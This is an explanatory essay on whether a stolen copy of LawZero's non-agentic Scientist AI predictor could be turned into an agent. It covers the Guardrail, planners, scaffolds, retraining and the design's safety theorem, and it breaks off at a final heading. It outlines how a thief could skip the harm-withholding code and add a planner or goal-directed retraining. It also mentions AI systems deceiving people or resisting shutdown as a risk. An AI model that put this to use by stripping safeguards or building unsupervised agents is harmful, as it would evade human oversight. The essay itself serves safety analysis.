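# Can a stolen non-agentic predictor be turned into an agent?

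## What a non-agentic predictor is and what a thief would take

A non-agentic predictor is an AI system that only estimates how likely things are. A user gives it a statement, such as a weather forecast or a claim about a drug, and it returns a probability. An agent chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to have. AI companies now compete mainly to build agents, which write software, browse the web and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some researchers think this is dangerous, because a capable system with goals of its own may deceive people or resist shutdown to achieve those goals. They propose building very capable predictors instead.

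The most developed proposal is the Scientist AI from LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. Like any neural network, a finished Scientist AI would exist as a file of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of that file could run the model and train it further outside LawZero's software. The copy's safety would depend on how much of the design's safety is in the file.

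### How the Scientist AI works

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. The design's central component, the Predictor (written Q), takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true given x. LawZero's plain-language companion, *The Case for Scientist AI*, uses the example of the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, with 0.05 as the output. A large language model also computes probabilities, but they are the probabilities that a text will continue with particular words, and a very likely continuation can still be false.

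Q should approximate a Bayesian posterior probability. The prior, P₀, assigns probabilities to a huge range of possible causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions. Conditioning the prior on a fixed dataset Dₙ of n observations gives the posterior Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ), which is what an ideal reasoner would believe on that evidence. Nobody can compute Pₙ exactly, so training moves Q towards it by reducing an error score that reaches zero only when Q matches Pₙ on every query. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor honest in the narrow sense that its answers depend on the prior, the kind of model and the data, and never on what somebody will do with the answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong if there is little data.

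Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues point out in *The Scientist AI* that people write to persuade, entertain and coordinate, so a model that learns to continue their text picks up the habits of people pursuing goals. LawZero's remedy is contextualization, which rewrites every training record as either a fact or a communication act before training. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems are recorded as facts. Everything else is recorded as a communication act, meaning that a particular source said something at a particular time and place. For example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ says the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, whether or not the Earth is accelerating. The truth of the claim itself becomes a latent variable, which nobody observes directly and the Predictor has to infer from everything else. If flat-earth pages flooded the internet, a model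 trained this way should learn more about the people who write them without coming to share their view.

A second trained model, the Explainer, takes a query and proposes a handful of latent statements that might bear on the answer, and Q assigns each of them a probability. For example, if the query is whether a conjecture follows from some axioms, Q could answer in one quick pass, or the Explainer could propose several proof sketches, Q could judge their steps, and the system could average the results. During training, whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, the Explainer has to include "x is true" among the possible explanations, so that the Predictor learns to judge the claim as well as the person making it. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call the two models the generator and the estimator, allow the generator to produce misleading or even self-serving arguments because a neutral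 estimator then checks them.

The remaining requirement on training, consequence-invariance, forbids ever rewarding a predictor for the effects of its outputs. LawZero illustrates the problem with a footballer who plays for Brazil and must also predict Brazil's World Cup results. He can be perfectly accurate by predicting a defeat and then throwing the game. To remove that incentive, LawZero would score Q only against the fixed dataset. This excludes ordinary reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model's outputs more likely when their results earn reward. It also excludes less obvious feedback, such as saving several versions of the model and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best after release.

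A consequence-invariant Predictor can still learn about consequences. Bengio and colleagues require it to answer questions about interventions, including what would happen if the system released a given answer. A finished Predictor would have no preferences about outcomes but, if the design worked, would have extensive knowledge of cause and effect.

Around the trained models sits ordinary code, which LawZero calls the Scaffold. It sends queries to Q and decides what to release. Part of it is the Guardrail, which puts two more questions to the Predictor: how likely is some harm H, chosen by the designers, if this answer goes out, and how likely is it if the system stays silent? It compares the two on the log-odds scale, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer q when

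logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, stay silent) ≥ α.

Here c is the conversation's context and α is a threshold that the designers set. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether steps X, Y and Z would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q estimates the chance at 55%. The Guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this number leads to harm, and the user sees only a symbol meaning "no prediction". LawZero gives no figure for the risk of harm if the number is withheld. If that risk were 1%, the difference in log-odds would be about 3.7.

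### Agency as a matter of degree

Fornasiere and colleagues describe how far such a system is from being an agent by splitting agency into three pillars, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree.

Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to give high probability to the right label does not have it, but acquires a preference if developers give one label double weight. Intelligence, the third pillar, covers learning, memory and reasoning.

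A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three of intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. The designers start from the idea that taking away any one of these removes much of the risk. A highly intelligent system with goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and a system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them for anything in particular. The Scientist AI is supposed to be as intelligent as possible, with few affordances and a marked lack of goals.

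The classifier example shows how small a change can create a preference where there was none. Intelligence is the pillar that LawZero wants to build up, and a thief who takes the weights gets it. Whether the other two pillars stay low after a theft depends on what was keeping them low.

### What is in the file and what is around it

| Part of the design | Where it sits | What happens after a theft |
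|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of causes and consequences | Weights | The thief has it |
| Absence of trained goals | Weights | It lasts until someone retrains the model |
| Distinction between facts and reports of what people said | Weights | The thief can ask in either form |
| Estimates of harm | Weights | The thief can read them and ignore them |
| Rule that withholds harmful answers | Scaffold code | The thief need not run it |
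| Facts-only interface | Deployment | The thief need not run it |
| Ban on asking what agents would do | Deployment | The thief need not run it |

The Guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate harm, so a thief would get that ability too. The refusal comes from a short piece of code outside the Predictor, which compares the estimate with a threshold. Q on its own always returns a number. Bengio and colleagues say they do not intend to deploy Q without the Guardrail, because of the risk of misuse.

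Fornasiere and colleagues propose the two limits on the public interface and are optimistic that they may be enough for safe public access. Users could ask questions only in the form that contextualization reserves for facts, and could not ask about the behaviour of agents, such as what an expert chemist would do in the user's position. Another copy of the Scientist AI would filter out such questions, along with any that seemed likely to cause significant harm.

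The ban on questions about agents matters because a model that has learned how people behave can forecast what a skilled person would do next, and a program that carries out each forecast in turn will behave much like that person. Contextualization keeps this knowledge and labels it as knowledge about people. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would retain enough information for someone to recover, in principle, the next-word probabilities of an ordinary language model. They offer this argument, which they have not tested, as reassurance that the design gives up no predictive power. If they are right, a thief would also get much of what an ordinary language model can do.

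Q is also stateless by definition, meaning that each answer depends only on the current query. But the software that calls Q can store earlier answers and add them to the next context, and LawZero's own Guardrail may receive a history of past queries this way.

A thief would probably take the Explainer as well, since it is a trained model that the Predictor uses for its more careful answers. LawZero holds the Explainer to a lower standard of neutrality and relies on the Predictor to check its output. That check works only while the two models run together as intended.

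### Three ways to add agency

AI developers routinely turn one kind of predictor, the base model, into assistants and agents. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Developers fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its weights, and they often use RL. A thief could retrain a stolen predictor in the same way, or could leave its weights unchanged and add software.

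One such piece of software is a planner, a program that compares possible actions by their predicted outcomes and picks one. The planner adds a preference to the predictor's forecasts, so the goal-directedness comes from outside the predictor. Another is a scaffold, code that gives a model memory, tools and a repeated cycle of observing and acting. It mainly expands what the model can do, and the goal can be a line of text that the thief types in. LawZero's Scaffold is a cautious example of such code. Retraining instead puts the preference into the model's weights. A thief could combine all three methods, and Fornasiere and colleagues accept that an ordinary text predictor easily acquires goals through scaffolding or further training.

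"Non-agentic" can therefore mean either that training left no preference about outcomes in the weights, or that nothing in the running system, including its code, its tools and the operator's instructions, selects actions for their results. Adding a planner or a scaffold can make the second claim false while leaving the weights unchanged and the first claim true. Retraining towards a goal makes both false. Bengio and colleagues accept this distinction. They say that a system combining Q with an untrusted agentic model may be agentic even if Q is not, and their safety theorem concerns only dangers that arise inside the Predictor.

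So the dispute about theft is mostly about how much effort it takes to turn the Predictor into a capable agent. If a modest program is enough, the weights' lack of goals protects nobody once they leak. It offers some protection if the conversion takes training that only a large laboratory can afford, at least against thieves with less money.

### What LawZero has built by late 2026

A trained Scientist AI that someone could steal does not appear to exist yet. The July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues is theoretical. It lists the conditions that contextualization must meet, but it gives no finished algorithm and leaves experiments to future work. The Predictor is not supposed to start from an existing language model, although Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning one on contextualized data could give early evidence about the approach. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under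 way, with tests of each component at increasing scale.

As of late November 2026, none of the work on LawZero's *Research* page reports a trained Predictor. The only experimental paper there is about existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity at a chosen sentence, by blanking out part of that activity or adding random noise to it, and then asked the models which sentence was affected. The models could often answer perfectly. This bears on whether a model might notice that it is in training, which matters to LawZero, but the experiment did not test the Scientist AI.

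Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, reported that LawZero would use the money for an office in Berlin and for dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada, which it says it needs to pursue its research at scale. More precisely, the funding is a commitment of up to 300 million Canadian dollars, according to LawZero's announcement (2026). According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the Scientist AI will first be used to monitor other companies' agents and block actions that look too risky.

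Until then, researchers have to use substitutes to study how a stolen Predictor would behave. Base models are the obvious choice, but they learned from raw text and already imitate people with goals, so they may be easier to turn into agents than a Predictor that learned from contextualized records. World models predict how a situation will develop, often given an action, which is closer to how the Predictor would forecast the effects of interventions. But most world models cover only a single game or a robot's surroundings, a far narrower range than LawZero intends for the Predictor.

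## How predictions become choices, in theory

In decision theory, an agent has a probability for each outcome that an action might lead to, and a utility for each outcome, which is a number measuring how much the agent wants it. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility: the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A predictor already supplies the probabilities. If the utility is 1 when some goal G comes about and 0 when it does not, the expected utility of an action is simply the probability of G, and the planner fits on one line:

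choose the action a with the highest Q(G | x, do(a))

Here x describes the situation. The notation do(a), from the study of causation, means intervening to perform a, as opposed to learning that a happened.

A predictor combined with this one rule is an agent by the usual definitions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines an optimal agent as a policy (a rule that turns situations and goals into actions) that maximizes the chance of achieving each goal in a given set. A perfect predictor with the one-line planner does this for any goal that a single action can settle. Because G is just text, the operator can change the goal between queries.

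The definition is easy to meet because it does not require competence. The same rule attached to a predictor that guesses at random is also an agent, though a useless one. The benefit to a thief depends on how prediction errors lead to bad choices.

### One choice between a few actions

Suppose that every estimate is within e of the truth. Let p(a) be the true chance that action a reaches the goal and q(a) the predictor's estimate. Let a* be the best action and b the one that the planner picks. Then

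p(b) ≥ q(b) − e ≥ q(a*) − e ≥ p(a*) − 2e

The first and last steps use the accuracy assumption. The middle step holds because the planner picked b, so q(b) is at least q(a*). The chosen action is therefore at most 2e worse than the best one.

If two actions have true chances of 0.60 and 0.55 and e is 0.03, the predictor could, in the worst case, estimate the better action at 0.57 and the worse one at 0.58. The planner would then pick the worse action and lose 0.05, which is within the limit of 0.06. If the worse action had a true chance of only 0.53, its estimate could not exceed 0.56, so the planner would always choose correctly. Errors that affect all actions equally don't change the planner's choice, because they leave the ranking unchanged.

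A moderately accurate predictor is enough for decent single choices, provided that it is accurate about every action being compared. LawZero's argument for accuracy does not guarantee this. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with more training, the Predictor's answers approach the Bayesian posterior on all but a share of deployment queries that shrinks toward zero. They add that any Predictor with finite training may still be overconfident on some rare queries. A thief's planner would query the Predictor about actions that nobody has tried, which may well be among those rare queries. The posterior itself can also be far from the true probability when data are scarce.

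Calibration alone does not help much either, because a planner needs estimates that differ when the true chances differ. A predictor is calibrated if events it gives a 60% chance happen 60% of the time. If the two actions above came up equally often, a predictor that answered 0.575 for both would be perfectly calibrated, but the planner would have no basis for choosing between them.

### Choosing among many actions

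Choosing the action with the highest estimate tends to select an overestimate, an effect that decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Suppose that 1,000 actions all have a true chance of success of 0.50, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 1,000 such errors is on average about 3.24 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages about 0.66. The average is about 0.58 with ten actions and 0.74 with a million.

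If the actions really are equally good, the thief is disappointed but loses nothing. The thief loses when the predictor is more accurate about some actions than others. Suppose there is one more action, with a true chance of 0.60, and the predictor estimates it exactly. At least one of the 1,000 worse actions will almost certainly look better than 0.60, so the planner will choose an action with a true chance 0.10 lower than the best one. A wide search therefore biases the planner towards actions whose effects the predictor estimates least accurately.

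Exact Bayesian estimates avoid the curse because they already allow for error. Suppose the true chances of the 1,000 actions vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the raw estimates of those chances have errors of the same size. The action with the highest raw estimate would then have an estimate of about 0.73 and a true chance of about 0.61. A Bayesian who knew both spreads would halve every deviation from 0.50 and report 0.61. LawZero wants to train the Predictor towards such estimates, so a thief could trust its top score more. But the trained Q would still differ somewhat from the exact posterior, and picking the highest score would favor actions whose chances Q overestimates.

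### Plans with many steps

Most goals take more than one action. A planner can simulate a longer plan by asking the predictor what would follow the first action, adding the answer to the context, and asking about the next action. Errors compound over these steps. If a plan has 20 steps that must all work, and each works 95% of the time, the whole plan works 36% of the time. A predictor that estimates 98% for each step, an error of 0.03 as before, gives the plan a 67% chance.

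Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, introduced the general result, now called the simulation lemma. It concerns the gap between the total reward that a fixed way of acting would collect in the model and the total it would collect in reality. A reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor below 1, so the planner in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on reinforcement learning, gives the lemma as an exact identity:

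true value − simulated value = γ (I − γP̂)⁻¹ (P − P̂) V

P holds the true probabilities of moving from one state to another, and P̂ holds the model's estimates of them. V is the true future reward from each state, and I is the identity matrix. The term (P − P̂)V is the error in estimated reward from one mispredicted step. The inverse matrix adds up that error over all the simulated steps.

If each simulated step goes wrong with probability at most ε, and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the identity implies a gap of at most γε/(1 − γ)². When ε is 1%, the gap is at most 0.9 out of a possible total of 10 for a planner that looks about 10 steps ahead, but the limit rises to 99 out of 100 for one that looks 100 steps ahead, which rules out almost nothing. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes this growth with the square of the horizon.

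Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the older bounds overestimate how errors compound, because a simulation that has already left the true path cannot leave it again. The chance that it is still on the path after t steps is at least (1 − ε)ᵗ. This lowers the limit from 99 to about 50, which is still half of all the reward available.

The survey also gives a version of the lemma with a second source of error, the difference between the new way of acting and the one that produced the training data. A plan made of things people often do would therefore be easier to predict than an original one.

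A planner can limit how much errors compound by planning again after every real step, so that each simulation starts from what actually happened. The Scientist AI's Predictor takes statements in ordinary language, so a thief might also be able to ask in one query whether a whole plan would succeed, instead of simulating each step. Errors would then no longer compound in the planner's code, but the Predictor's single answer would have to be right about a long chain of events.

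Longer plans also require more search. With 10 possible actions at each step, there are 10 billion 10-step plans. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm* gives a way to find a near-optimal action from a limited sample of possible futures, but its running time still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and the paper proves that this is unavoidable without further assumptions. Practical planners rely on such assumptions or use another model to pick out a few promising actions.

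### AIXI, an agent made from a predictor and a planner

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the standard mathematical construction of an agent from a pure predictor and a planner. The predictor is a form of Solomonoff induction. It considers every computer program that could be generating the agent's observations and discards those that contradict the record so far. It gives each remaining program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight.

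The planner looks m steps beyond the present one. It averages over what the agent might observe and takes the maximum over what the agent might do, alternating between the two. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the chosen action as

aₜ* = argmax(aₜ) Σ(oₜ, rₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘ, rₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

where a is an action, o an observation and r a reward. The final sum runs over all programs q that would produce these observations and rewards in response to these actions. That sum is the predictor, and it contains no preference about anything. The rewards and the maximisation come from the planner. LawZero's prior also favours short descriptions, so an ideal Scientist AI Predictor would be a close relative of AIXI's predictive half.

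Nobody can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program. Veness and colleagues replaced both halves with something computable. Their predictor mixes many simple models, each of which predicts the next bit of experience from the most recent ones. Their planner is a Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates random futures and spends more of them on the actions that look promising. The program started without the rules of any game and came close to optimal play on eight small tasks:

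| Task | Steps of experience | Search time per move |
|---|---|---|
| Four-cell corridor with a reward in one cell | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Maze with a piece of cheese | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| 4 × 4 grid with a reward in one corner | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tiger: listen, then open one of two doors | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Tiger, but the player must also stand up | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
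| Tic-tac-toe against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
| Three-card poker against an optimal opponent | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

The cheese maze shows how much computation a good search method saves. The maze has 4 actions and 16 possible observations, so an exhaustive search 8 steps ahead would have to check about 280 trillion branches, not counting the rewards. The program needed only 500 simulated futures per move.

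Veness and colleagues also tried a much cruder planner, which compared only the first moves and assumed random play afterwards. Scores hardly changed on most tasks. In the cheese maze, for example, the score fell from 1.28 to 1.25 points per step. The exception was the harder tiger task, where the score fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In that task, the player can hear the tiger only while seated but has to stand before opening a door, so the order of several moves matters. Veness and colleagues think their tasks were simple enough for an accurate model to matter more than deep planning.

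Their largest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings. The game has about 10⁶⁰ possible states, and the program did not master it. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. It also sometimes moved erratically in long empty corridors. Its scores rose with more experience and more search.

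The predictor was one of the program's main weaknesses. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect the program to cope with real images or sound. A thief with a copy of the Scientist AI would have a far stronger predictor and could write the planner separately. But the AIXI program had the advantages of continually learning from the results of its own actions and receiving a reward with every observation. A stolen Predictor would have fixed weights unless the thief retrained it, and the thief would have to put the goal into words.

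### When a predictor treats its own actions as evidence

In AIXI's formula, actions are inputs from outside. They can affect what the agent observes later, but they are not evidence about anything that happened earlier. A model that only learns to continue sequences does not treat actions differently from observations. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* how this leads to an error they call self-delusion.

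In their simplest example, a prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box contains a frog. The training data come from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A predictor trained on these records, without access to what the expert knew, learns that the opened box always contains the prize, which is correct as a prediction about the expert.

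A planner queries the predictor for the chance of a prize given that someone opens box 1. The predictor gives 1, and it gives 1 for box 2 as well. For a player who does not know where the prize is, the true chance is ½ for either box. Suppose the planner has a third option, a machine that gives out the same prize 80% of the time. The planner would choose a box over the machine and win half the time.

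The cure is to ask about an intervention. Let θ be the box that holds the prize:

P(prize | open 1) = Σ(θ) P(prize | θ, open 1) P(θ | open 1) = 1

P(prize | do(open 1)) = Σ(θ) P(prize | θ, open 1) P(θ) = ½

In the first line, opening box 1 counts as evidence that the prize is there, as it would if the expert had opened the box. In the second line, the probability of each location stays at ½, because a choice made without knowing where the prize is is not evidence of its location.

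Programs that imitate an expert by carrying out each predicted move have the same problem. Ortega and colleagues tested this on a gambling game with five arms. The best arm paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knew which arm was best and chose it 60% of the time. They ran the imitator three times with each of two methods, for 20 rounds per run. When it treated its own past moves as evidence, as if an expert had made them for a reason, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it explored more and was mostly playing the best arm by the end of all three runs.

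Computing an intervention requires knowing what causes what. If someone hid the prize after the player had chosen, and always in the chosen box, opening box 1 would guarantee the prize. Records of an expert's moves may fit equally well whether the prize was hidden before or after the choice. But the problem disappears when the predictor can observe whatever the expert knew, and Ortega and colleagues expect many practical tasks to be close to that case.

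*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes another problem, predictor-policy incoherence, which asking about interventions does not solve. It can arise when the training data contain a few excellent players among many poor ones. A chess sacrifice that wins only with precise follow-up will usually lose in such data, so the predictor correctly gives it a low chance of success. A planner that could find the follow-up moves should play it anyway. Specifying the first move as an intervention does not fix this, because the forecast is still based on an ordinary player making the later moves. The planner would have to specify or search those moves as well.

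### Whether the Scientist AI would be easier to convert

The theory suggests that a thief who adds a planner would do better with LawZero's predictor than with an ordinary language model. Ordinary language models learn from text by people who knew things that the text leaves out, as in the two-box example. Ortega and colleagues conclude that expert records alone cannot fix this in general, and that training must also supply causal models that include the hidden factors. LawZero's design is meant to do this by having the Explainer propose those factors.

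The required training on interventions should also help. Bengio and colleagues include it because publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. They specify that releasing an answer may alter the Predictor's estimates about the future but never its estimates about the past, and this restriction prevents self-delusion.

The requirement formally covers only the system's own answers, and a thief would want to ask about other actions, such as sending an email. But Bengio and colleagues suggest one training method that generates intervention questions from sampled pieces of causal models. Those questions could involve any kind of action, so a Predictor trained on them would probably handle the thief's questions too. This training is only a plan for now, and the paper's formal language does not yet include interventions.

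The Guardrail already does something close to planning when it compares the harm from answering with the harm from not answering. A planner makes the same kind of comparison, but among more options and for a goal instead of a harm. If the Predictor is accurate enough to make the Guardrail reliable, it should also support at least simple planning about the same kinds of outcomes.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the original proposal for LawZero's Scientist AI, describes how to use probabilistic predictions to design experiments, so that science would not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. Choosing the experiment with the greatest expected gain in knowledge applies the same decision rule, with knowledge as the goal.

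The effect of the training target is less certain. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough training, the Predictor will rarely be confident where the exact posterior is not. This would help the thief, because confident mistakes mislead a planner most. But "rarely" refers to an average over queries, and a planner that compares thousands of actions will tend to find the exceptions. An honest predictor may also be too uncertain to rank the options. The thief would then have to try some of them and add the results to the context.

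These advantages apply to planners. They matter much less to a thief who retrains a model with reinforcement learning, because the model then learns from the results of its own actions. A thief can also retrain an ordinary language model this way.

### Agents contain world models

Richens and colleagues proved a result in the opposite direction, that any sufficiently general agent must contain a world model. They consider a world with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent sees the whole state and can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Then anyone who can watch what the agent does when given different goals can work out each transition probability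 P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 if the agent can handle 101 subgoals in a row, and about 0.007 if it can handle 10,001.

In the proof, the agent chooses between two incompatible goals. For example, one goal might be for an action to produce a certain result at most k times in n tries, and the other for it to do so more than k times. A competent agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, so the value of k at which it switches reveals how often the action produces that result.

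Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The method recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agent failed completely at some goals. They also proved that the method must fail for agents that care only about the next step, since such an agent can choose perfectly without revealing the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the world and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to recover a model.

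Turning a world model into an agent takes a planner, which may need a lot of computation. Richens and colleagues write that learning to be a capable agent is "informationally equivalent" to learning an accurate world model, and that an accurate model is enough to find a good policy for any well-defined goal. But their theorem derives the model from a capable agent, and it doesn't limit how much computation a planner needs to go the other way. The rules of chess, for example, are a perfect world model of the board because they predict the position after any legal move without error. A program with only those rules still has to search an enormous number of continuations to play well.

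The theorem also covers fewer systems than the term "world model" suggests, because its world model is a full set of transition probabilities for a small, closed world. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people now use the term for many other things, including models that generate video, and that a useful world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. A model that leaves out whatever the thief's goal depends on would be little use to a planner.

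How close a predictor is to being an agent therefore depends on which questions it answers well. If it predicts only how each chess move changes the board, the planner must do nearly all the work of choosing a move. If it could accurately estimate White's chance of winning after each move, assuming strong play afterward, it would need only the one-line rule. LawZero wants its Predictor to answer questions about distant consequences as well as immediate ones, and the better it does so, the less a thief would have to add.

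## What the designers' safety argument says about a stolen predictor

LawZero has a mathematical argument that its Predictor would have no goals of its own after training. If the argument holds, the absence of goals is a property of the weights, so a stolen copy would have no goals either. How much protection this offers depends on what the argument assumes about how people train and run the Predictor.

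### Why the weights should contain no goals

A neural network starts with random weights. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that these are very unlikely to produce the many coordinated choices needed to pursue a goal in a complicated world. Training then moves the network towards the Bayesian posterior, which has no preferences. The network could still acquire a goal during training, but consequence-invariance should make that unlikely, because the training signal contains no information about the predictions' effects.

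Bengio and colleagues turn this idea into a condition on the finished predictor. Suppose someone relabels future events without changing the past or any prior probabilities, for example by swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. A predictor is consequence-invariant if the relabelling changes none of its answers. A predictor that slanted its answers to bring about heads would fail this condition.

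Their main example is a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step, where the published forecast influences the move. Any forecast between 25% and 75% becomes accurate once it is published, so if the system announces a 60% chance of a step up, the chance becomes 60%. A predictor that wanted to bring the number to 10 could forecast a likely rise whenever the number was below 10 and a likely fall whenever it was above. A consequence-invariant predictor can't do this, because up and down are mirror images in this example. If it pushes the number up at −5, it has to push it down equally hard at 5. It could still steer the number towards 0, which is its own mirror image, and Bengio and colleagues point out this gap themselves.

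The designers prove that the exact Bayesian posterior meets the invariance condition. A partly trained network almost certainly fails it, because its errors won't be symmetrical. The designers therefore require invariance only of the training process, and they need a further argument that the network's remaining errors will not add up to a goal.

The same example shows how easily an operator could put a goal back. Suppose a few lines of code publish a forecast of 75% whenever the number is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above. Every forecast turns out to be accurate and the weights don't change, but the number moves to 10 and stays near it. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice between equally accurate forecasts to the Scaffold and require explicit, audited rules for making it, but a thief would write those rules without an audit.

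### The safety theorem

A further argument concerns harms that require more than one wrong answer, such as the system escaping human oversight or helping someone accumulate a dangerous amount of power. Such a harm would get past the Guardrail only if the Predictor consistently underestimated the risk across many queries or users.

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if running it behind the Guardrail raises the log-odds of the harm H by more than a threshold, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. The exact posterior supplies both probabilities. They then sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss, the error score that training reduces, so that each band contains predictors that are about equally far from the posterior overall. Theorem 5.26 states that, at every training step t,

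νₜ(dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The left side is the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor by step t. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are still random. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a trillion were dangerous at the start, and training could raise the share at most a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

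The proof is short. In each band, the share of dangerous predictors before training is at most R_shell, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad. The share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in every band, and so is the average over the bands. The hard part is showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

The argument for R_shell is geometric. A predictor that answers d different queries can be wrong in d different directions, and a harmful plan depends on only m of those queries. If the errors pointed in a random direction, the m queries would on average receive a fraction m/d of the total squared error, and a much larger fraction would be extremely unlikely. If 10,000 of a million queries matter, the average is 1%, and by Bengio and colleagues' formula the chance of reaching even 2% is below 10⁻⁸⁴⁹. Errors in real networks may be less evenly spread. Bengio and colleagues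 acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be far more common if the errors that matter happen to be ones that barely affect the loss.

For C_bad, the designers argue that training depends only on quantities such as the loss and its gradients (how the loss changes as the weights change), so it can favor dangerous predictors only if these quantities correlate with danger. Without a signal about consequences, such a correlation would be accidental.

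Neither factor can be computed in practice. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many networks from different random starts and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not prove it. They also offer a weaker result for readers who doubt the claim about C_bad. With enough training, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system is then safe if the posterior is safe behind the Guardrail.

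### A chance of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

To show how rare dangerous predictors might be, Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. The harm is severe psychological damage to 100 users who were healthy at the start. It would take a long period of gradual influence, with perhaps 100 critical messages per user, and the Predictor would have to misjudge every one of these 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all of them is

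0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰

Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. Whether the errors are independent still matters, because a neural network's errors often have a common cause. A predictor that underestimated the harm done by flattery, for example, might make the same mistake with every user. If the 10,000 errors came from 10 independent causes, each present in 1% of predictors, the share of predictors making all the errors would be 10⁻²⁰, and if they came from a single such cause, it would be 1 in 100.

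The more detailed version of the designers' bound counts only independent errors. The designers accept that a systematic misunderstanding of harm would be dangerous. They expect it to be rare because it would conflict with what the Predictor has learned from paraphrases, contradictions and other related statements, and training penalizes such conflicts.

### What changes after a theft

The theorem covers a Predictor behind its Guardrail. If an accurate answer to a question would help someone make a toxin, the Guardrail is supposed to withhold it, so the answer does not make the Predictor dangerous by the theorem's definition. But even a Predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior perfectly would be dangerous in the ordinary sense if a thief ran it without the Guardrail, because it would answer such questions as accurately as the evidence allowed.

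Bengio and colleagues explicitly say that their safety argument does not cover misuse by people who deliberately deploy an honest Predictor in harmful ways, queries written to trick the system, or the safety of agentic scaffolds built on top of the Predictor.

The probability νₜ also refers to LawZero's training process. A thief who trains the Predictor further runs a different process, and nobody has argued that C_bad is small for that one. Bengio and colleagues write that training the Predictor on the results of its own actions "leaves the setting analyzed here" and brings back the pressure towards goals that the design is meant to exclude.

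Part of the argument still applies if the thief adds only a planner, because the weights are unchanged. If the theorem's premises were true of LawZero's training, the Predictor probably still has no hidden goal. This would reduce one danger, that an agent pursues something its operator never chose. But it would also make the stolen Predictor more useful, since the thief could rely on its forecasts without worrying that they were meant to mislead.

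### Why rarity does not stop someone who supplies feedback

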